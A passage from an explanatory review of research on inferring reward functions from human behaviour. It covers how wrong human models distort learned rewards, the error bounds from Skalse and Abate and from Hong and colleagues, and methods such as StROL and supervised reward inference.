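Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief about what to expect from a robot as one that leads people to give the preferences that produce the best possible robot after training. People should expect perfection if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free and the robot can learn any behaviour, but often shouldn't if data is limited or the robot can't learn every behaviour.

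They also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose the person's estimate of the long-run value of one action in one situation differs from the ideal by δ. The trained robot then loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

in expected reward, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which each further step into the future shrinks a reward. The reason is roughly that an error of δ can reverse a preference only between actions whose values are within δ of each other. Each visit to the situation then loses at most δ, and the discounted number of visits can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

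With δ = 2, the limit is 20 points at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. This limit is loose for long tasks because it allows for a robot that returns to the same situation at every step. The proof covers only comparisons between single actions, in a setting where the robot learns about each situation separately. When the researchers varied the beliefs directly in simulations, the best results usually came from beliefs close to the ideal, and assuming a perfect robot often gave worse results.

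Their human study recruited 259 people for a driving task and analysed data from 138. Information that changed what participants believed about the car's abilities also significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. This supports the basic claim that such beliefs matter, but people could be sensitive to a car's abilities without weighing advantages as the formula describes. Excluding nearly half of the recruits could also bias the comparison if the exclusions depended on what people had been led to believe.

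Dandekar and colleagues do not suggest calculating the ideal belief in practice, because that belief depends on how training will turn out. But a designer could tell people what similar robots tend to get wrong, to keep them from comparing clips as if the robot were perfect.

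## How large the reward error can become, and how to limit it

Dandekar and colleagues proved their limit for a wrong belief about a single action. Real models of people are wrong in several ways at once, and often only slightly. If a slightly wrong model always led to a slightly wrong reward function, researchers could improve their models gradually and expect robots to improve too. Two groups have studied whether this is true, and their answers seem at first to conflict.

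### When a wrong model still gives the right reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a human model as a function f that turns a reward function into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The person's real behaviour comes from a different function, g. Someone with the true reward function R* behaves as g(R*), and with unlimited data the robot settles on a reward function R_h for which

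f(R_h) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if it meets three conditions. Every R_h that satisfies this equation must be equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The model must be able to explain any behaviour that g produces. When the model is correct, it must lead to a reward function equivalent to R*.

"Equivalent" can mean that R_h and R* have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The stricter meaning matters if the robot can't find or carry out a best policy.

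| The robot's human model | When it still finds the best policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only when the model is exactly right | Never |
| Boltzmann rationality | When the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | When only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | When only the weight on randomness is wrong |

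The maximum causal entropy model resembles the Boltzmann model, except that the person receives a bonus for acting unpredictably and plans for future bonuses too.

The Boltzmann model tolerates the most departure from its assumptions. Suppose the delivery robot's owner picks the better of two routes 60% of the time, however much better it is. The Boltzmann model is wrong about this owner because it predicts fewer mistakes when the difference between the routes is larger. If the robot can score every part of the map separately, it will still learn which route is best, though not by how much. But the owner who wrongly fears that mud will trap the robot usually picks the worse route, so this result does not protect against false beliefs.

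The tolerance for a wrong β assumes that the robot can change both the penalty per step and the penalty per patch. In an earlier example, a robot that assumed β = 5 learned w = 1.8 from an owner with w = 1 and β = 1, because it had to keep the penalty per step at 1. If it can change both penalties, it will learn 0.2 per step and 0.2 per patch. At β = 5, these penalties predict the owner's choices exactly, and their ratio is right. The tolerance also assumes unlimited data, which Ghosal and colleagues' simulated robots did not have.

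None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate presumed that values close to the true ones would give a reward function close to the true one, but they couldn't check this in a framework where two reward functions are either equivalent or not.

### Small errors that lead to opposite rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two reward functions are. They first remove everything that doesn't affect how the functions rank policies, such as potential shaping. They then scale each remainder to length 1 and halve the straight-line distance between the two. This STARC distance is 0 if the functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula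 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees and a right angle is 0.71. A small distance guarantees that a robot acting on one function loses little reward under the other, relative to the range of rewards available.

A human model f is now ε-robust to g if every R_h that satisfies f(R_h) = g(R*) lies within a distance ε of R*, with the same side conditions as before. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, f cannot be ε-robust to every g that differs slightly from it, for any ε below the maximum distance of 1. However small the differences a designer allows for, some can lead the robot to a nearly opposite reward function, although others, such as a wrong β, are harmless.

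Suppose two owners hardly care about mud. One loses 0.01 points per muddy patch, and the other gains 0.01. At β = 1, the first owner chooses a dry route over an equally long route with one muddy patch 50.25% of the time, and the second chooses the dry route 49.75% of the time. If the robot's model of these probabilities is off by half a percentage point, it can mistake one owner for the other, even though their preferences are opposite.

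Skalse and Abate concede that this case is not very worrying, because few people have reward functions so close to zero. But the theorem still holds if all the candidates must have the same size, because a reward function can be large overall even when the part that affects behaviour is tiny. The rest of its size can come from parts that don't affect behaviour, like the first section's points for entering and leaving a courtyard.

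The courtyard example also shows what a wrong discount factor can do. Suppose the delivery robot can go straight to its destination or pass through the courtyard first. Add 900 points for entering the courtyard and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two changes cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. A robot that assumes 0.9 therefore can't tell from anyone's behaviour whether the courtyard carries these points. If the owner's discount factor is 0.91, the changes make the courtyard route 10 points worse, because 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10. If both numbers were scaled up enough, the same error of 0.01 could outweigh everything else the owner wants. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the reward error can't be guaranteed to stay below a distance of 0.5, except in worlds where actions make no difference.

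The same is true when the robot is wrong about the dynamics. In the paper's example, an agent moves around a grid. On firm ground, it moves in the direction it chooses. On slippery ground, each move has an equal chance of going straight, drifting diagonally to one side, or drifting diagonally to the other. One reward function gives 1 point for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, choosing "right" earns 1 point on average under both functions. On firm ground, the second function makes left the better choice. A robot that wrongly thinks the ground is slippery could watch someone go right and learn the second function. If it later used that function with the correct dynamics, it would go left.

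If the assumed chance of slipping is only 1%, the trick still works, but the reward for a diagonal move to the right must rise from 2 to 199. Exploiting a smaller error in the model requires a more extreme reward function.

The robot may also get no sign that anything is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The reward function it recovers is therefore well defined even when the person doesn't behave as the model assumes, but it may not be the person's actual reward function.

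### A limit on the error

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also start with a negative result. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the true ones. They measure error in the reward function by the squared distance between the learned and true weights.

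The paper's negative result applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to push a lever. For any set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the robot's model, but whose demonstrations lead the robot to badly wrong weights. In the paper's example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. Smaller numbers earn more when the weight θ is near 0, and larger numbers earn more when it is near 1. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is almost 0, they overvalue a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If they then pick 1, the robot infers that θ is near 1 when it is actually almost 0.

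The construction is adversarial because it puts the person's bias exactly where the data are. It also relies on the technicality that the number 1 counts as the person's most likely choice because it has the highest probability density. But the interval is so narrow that the person rarely picks anything in it. If it is a trillionth wide, they do so about 3 times in 10,000.

For the positive result, Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of weights best fits the data under the person's true policy, and that these are the true weights. This rules out ambiguity and also unlucky samples. They also assume that the policies are strongly log-concave in the weights. Roughly, this means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against the weights, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

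(2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the situations the person gets into.

With unlimited data, the robot picks the weights that fit best under its own model. The true weights may fit worse, but by at most the KL divergence. Moving away from the best weights worsens the fit by at least (c/2) × distance², so the true weights can't be far away. This argument needs only the robot's model to be log-concave, though Hong and colleagues assume it for the person as well.

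Suppose the delivery robot's owner has w = 3 and takes the 2-step detour 77% of the time, instead of the 73% that the model predicts at β = 1. The robot will infer w = 3.2. The KL divergence is 0.0037, and if w must lie between 1 and 5, c is 0.045. The limit on the squared error is therefore 0.16, which allows w to be off by up to 0.4, twice the actual error of 0.2. If w could be as high as 12, c would fall to 0.000045 and the limit would allow an error of 12.7, which is more than the whole range of possible weights. The limit is useful only if the robot can rule out extreme weights, because the curve is almost flat where one option is nearly certain.

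The linear relationship Hong and colleagues describe is between the divergence and the squared error in the weights, so a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the permitted error. An improvement to the model that lowers this limit may not reduce the error itself. In Milli and Dragan's example, the model that predicted behaviour better was worse at inferring its cause.

Log-concavity can fail in ordinary tasks. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises, it never becomes more attractive again. In a 3-by-3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best action when the weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

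They also derive limits for particular errors. If the person's discount factor differs from the one the robot assumes, the KL divergence is at most proportional to the difference. This limit can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is 7.3, while a policy that always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.4 from one that picks among the four at random.

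### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether small model errors lead to small reward errors in practice. In three grid worlds, simulated people could go to a goal or stop at a nearer square worth 1 point, and a robot had to infer from their behavior how much the goal was worth. Some of these people underestimated the 30% chance of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. In a lunar lander game, the robot had to infer the landing pad's location from simulated players who either misjudged the engine or had not finished learning the game. In all the tests, a small divergence went with a small reward error.

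Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the lander game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues then improved the robot's model of people in steps, starting with a near-optimal policy and mixing in increasing amounts of the imitation policy. The reward error fell as the model became more accurate, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model could be disastrous.

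This is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. Each test had only one unknown number, which strongly affected behaviour. Mixing in the correct policy also reduces every error at once, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias usually leaves others in place. There is some evidence from more varied models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites an empirical study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human biases caused large reward errors, and more accurate models reduced them.

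### Why both conclusions can be true

The two groups assume different things and measure error differently.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which reward functions are possible | Usually any | Those with a limited set of weights, one of which fits best |
| When two reward functions are close | When they rank policies similarly | When their weights are similar |
| What they prove | Small model errors can cause large reward errors | Under log-concavity, small model errors cause small reward errors |

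The first row matters most. The courtyard example depends on the robot being able to add 900 points in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. A robot that can adjust only the mud penalty, w, can't do this. Suppose its owner has w = 3 and a discount factor of 0.91, and chooses between a 3-step route that starts with a patch of mud and a dry route of 5 steps. If the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.90, the same error of 0.01 as in the courtyard, it infers w = 2.95, which is off by only 0.05.

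Log-concavity excludes the courtyard problem for the same reason. If adding points to the courtyard changes no one's behaviour, the fit stays the same however many the robot adds. The curve is flat in that direction, so c is 0 and Hong and colleagues' formula gives no limit on the reward error. Skalse and Abate object that the uniqueness assumption is false in most real cases, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they left ambiguity aside.

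The measures of distance also disagree. Penalties of 1 per step and 3 per patch produce the same routes as penalties of 2 and 6, but the distance between the two pairs of weights is 3.2. Someone who loses 0.01 points per step and 0.03 per patch wants the opposite of someone who gains those amounts, but the distance between their weights is only 0.06. The STARC distance handles both cases correctly, but it scales every reward function to the same length, so it treats an owner with almost nothing at stake like one with a great deal at stake. Hong and colleagues compared weights because they didn't want to assume where the robot would later use the reward function. They admit that a small difference in weights can lead to very different behaviour in an unfavourable environment.

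Skalse and Abate's results also describe the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidates might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward function stays among them. That condition is hard to meet. The delivery robot avoids the courtyard problem because it considers only steps and mud, but for the same reason it can't learn that its owner dislikes slopes.

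*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives a guarantee under such a restriction. It assumes that the robot knows the features and can choose among several environments in which to ask for demonstrations. The robot first tries each environment in turn, then picks the one that should reveal most about the weights it is least sure of. After n rounds, the most reward it could lose in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If the human model is wrong, for example because it assumes the wrong β, the guarantee still holds with an extra error proportional to how far the person falls short of optimal behaviour under the model. More demonstrations won't remove this extra error, but a model that is only slightly wrong can't make it arbitrarily large.

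### Reshaping the robot's learning rule

If designers can't make the human model exactly right, they can try to make learning less sensitive to its errors. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that use gradient updates to learn from physical corrections. Someone who pushes a robot arm away from a pitcher a little too hard may make the robot overestimate how much they want to avoid the pitcher. If they then push the arm back too hard, the estimate can swing back and forth without settling.

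Mehta and colleagues treat the estimate as a dynamical system that should come to rest at the true weights θ*. Each correction changes the estimate by αg, where g is the direction given by the learning rule and α is the step size. Let e = θ* − θ be the current error. The new error is e − αg, and it is smaller than the old one exactly when

α²‖g‖² − 2α(e·g) < 0.

With a single weight, this means the step must go in the right direction and cover less than twice the remaining distance. If the true mud penalty is 3 and the estimate is 2, any step to a value between 2 and 4 reduces the error. The gradient observer from an earlier section, whose estimate kept moving between 2.85 and 3.15, doesn't reduce its error because each step covers exactly twice the remaining distance.

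StROL uses a neural network to add a correction to g, so that more of the pushes a person might make satisfy the condition. The robot doesn't know θ*, so it can't check the condition while it works with someone. Mehta and colleagues therefore train the network beforehand on simulated people. They draw true weights from a prior, work out the push that would best teach those weights, and add random noise. They then train the network to make the left-hand side of the condition as negative as possible. The correction can't be larger than the original update, so the person's push still has an influence.

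In one example, the person wants a robot either to avoid moving a cup over a laptop or to ignore the laptop. Under the original rule, similar pushes could teach the robot different things. With the correction, one broad range of pushes teaches it to avoid the laptop and the opposite range teaches it to ignore the laptop.

StROL therefore still needs a human model, and it adds assumptions about what people are likely to want. Mehta and colleagues tested what happens when the model or the assumptions are wrong, in simulations of highway driving and of a robot arm. StROL did significantly better than the existing methods when the simulated people resembled those in training. With noisier and more biased people, it kept its advantage with the arm but did only about as well as most of the other methods on the highway. When people wanted things that the prior did not include, it did about as well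 as the others in both settings.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. Each person taught three tasks with StROL and with two existing methods. Bobu and colleagues' method learns less from pushes it can't explain, and the other changes only one weight at a time.

| Measure | Effect of the learning method | Result for StROL |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent correcting the arm | F(2,22) = 5.60, p < .05 | Shorter than with either alternative |
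| Regret | F(1.33,14.65) = 9.11, p < .05 | Lower than with either alternative |
| How intuitive the teaching felt | F(2,70) = 21.30, p < .05 | Rated higher than either alternative |

The first two results are good evidence that StROL helps when the designer has a reasonable idea of what people might want. The third test seems to count each person's three tasks as if they came from different people, so it overstates the evidence. Only the third task involved weights outside the prior, so testing it separately would show most clearly how well StROL works when a person has an unexpected preference. Mehta and colleagues report lower regret across all the tasks but don't test that task separately.

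If the correction is too strong, the robot will keep settling on the preferences its designer expected, and the person won't be able to teach it anything else. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the robot could estimate how well the person teaches and weaken the correction for good teachers. The robot in these tests had every feature it needed, and StROL can't add a missing one.

### Learning from people whose rewards are known

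Another option is to do without an explicit human model. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) collect examples of behaviour from tasks whose reward functions they already know, and train a neural network to predict the reward from the behaviour. One part of the network summarises a set of trajectories, and the other uses this summary to predict the reward in a given situation. Training minimises the average squared difference between predicted and true rewards.

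The behaviour doesn't have to be a good attempt at the task. If people who want a cup moved always point at its destination, the network can learn what pointing means.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited training data, the prediction approaches the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each one is given the behaviour. A robot that maximises this average gets the highest expected reward it can with the information it has. The result assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the best fit, and that new users behave like the people in the training data.

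Even a perfect prediction of this kind can be wrong for every individual. In an earlier example, an owner with w = 1 who feared that mud would trap the robot chose the same routes as an owner with w = 3 who had no such fear. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, the network will predict w = 2. If they contain only people without the fear, it will predict w = 3, which is wrong for every new owner who has the fear. The method resolves the ambiguity by learning how common each explanation is, so it needs representative training data.

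The main tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The score is 1 if the robot brings the object or its gripper to the goal and 0 if it gets no closer. In one test, the robot had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but in the demonstrations it only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods unsurprisingly scored 0 or less, since they assume good demonstrations and had no labelled rewards to learn from.

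In a harder test, the demonstrations circled around the wrong position. Schwarzer and colleagues varied how much labelled data the network received.

| Training tasks | Labelled situations per task | Score for reaching | Score for picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Trained on the true rewards | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

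The first row required 12.8 million labels. These are easy to produce in a simulator, where a program can compute the reward for any situation, but people can't label that many by hand. For the simple reaching task, 1,000 labels for each of 80 tasks were enough for a score of 0.79, but that is still 80,000 labels.

The method also matched or beat the closest earlier method in every condition of an older benchmark, which uses grid worlds with several kinds of biased demonstrator, and it recovered nearly all the available reward. The earlier method learns a model of how people plan and then uses it to infer the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that skipping the planning model helped. In this benchmark, though, the network received the demonstrator's complete policy, which no one could observe in a real person.

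Most of the failures came from gaps in the labelled data. When the robot reached situations the labels didn't cover, the network sometimes predicted high rewards for them, and the robot learned to pursue those situations instead of the goal.

All the demonstrators were programs, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people. Researchers could give people a reward function to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues did to fit β, but people may behave differently when they pursue their own goals. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to train the network when the rewards have to be estimated, for instance from people's preferences. Those estimates would again depend on a model of how people choose.
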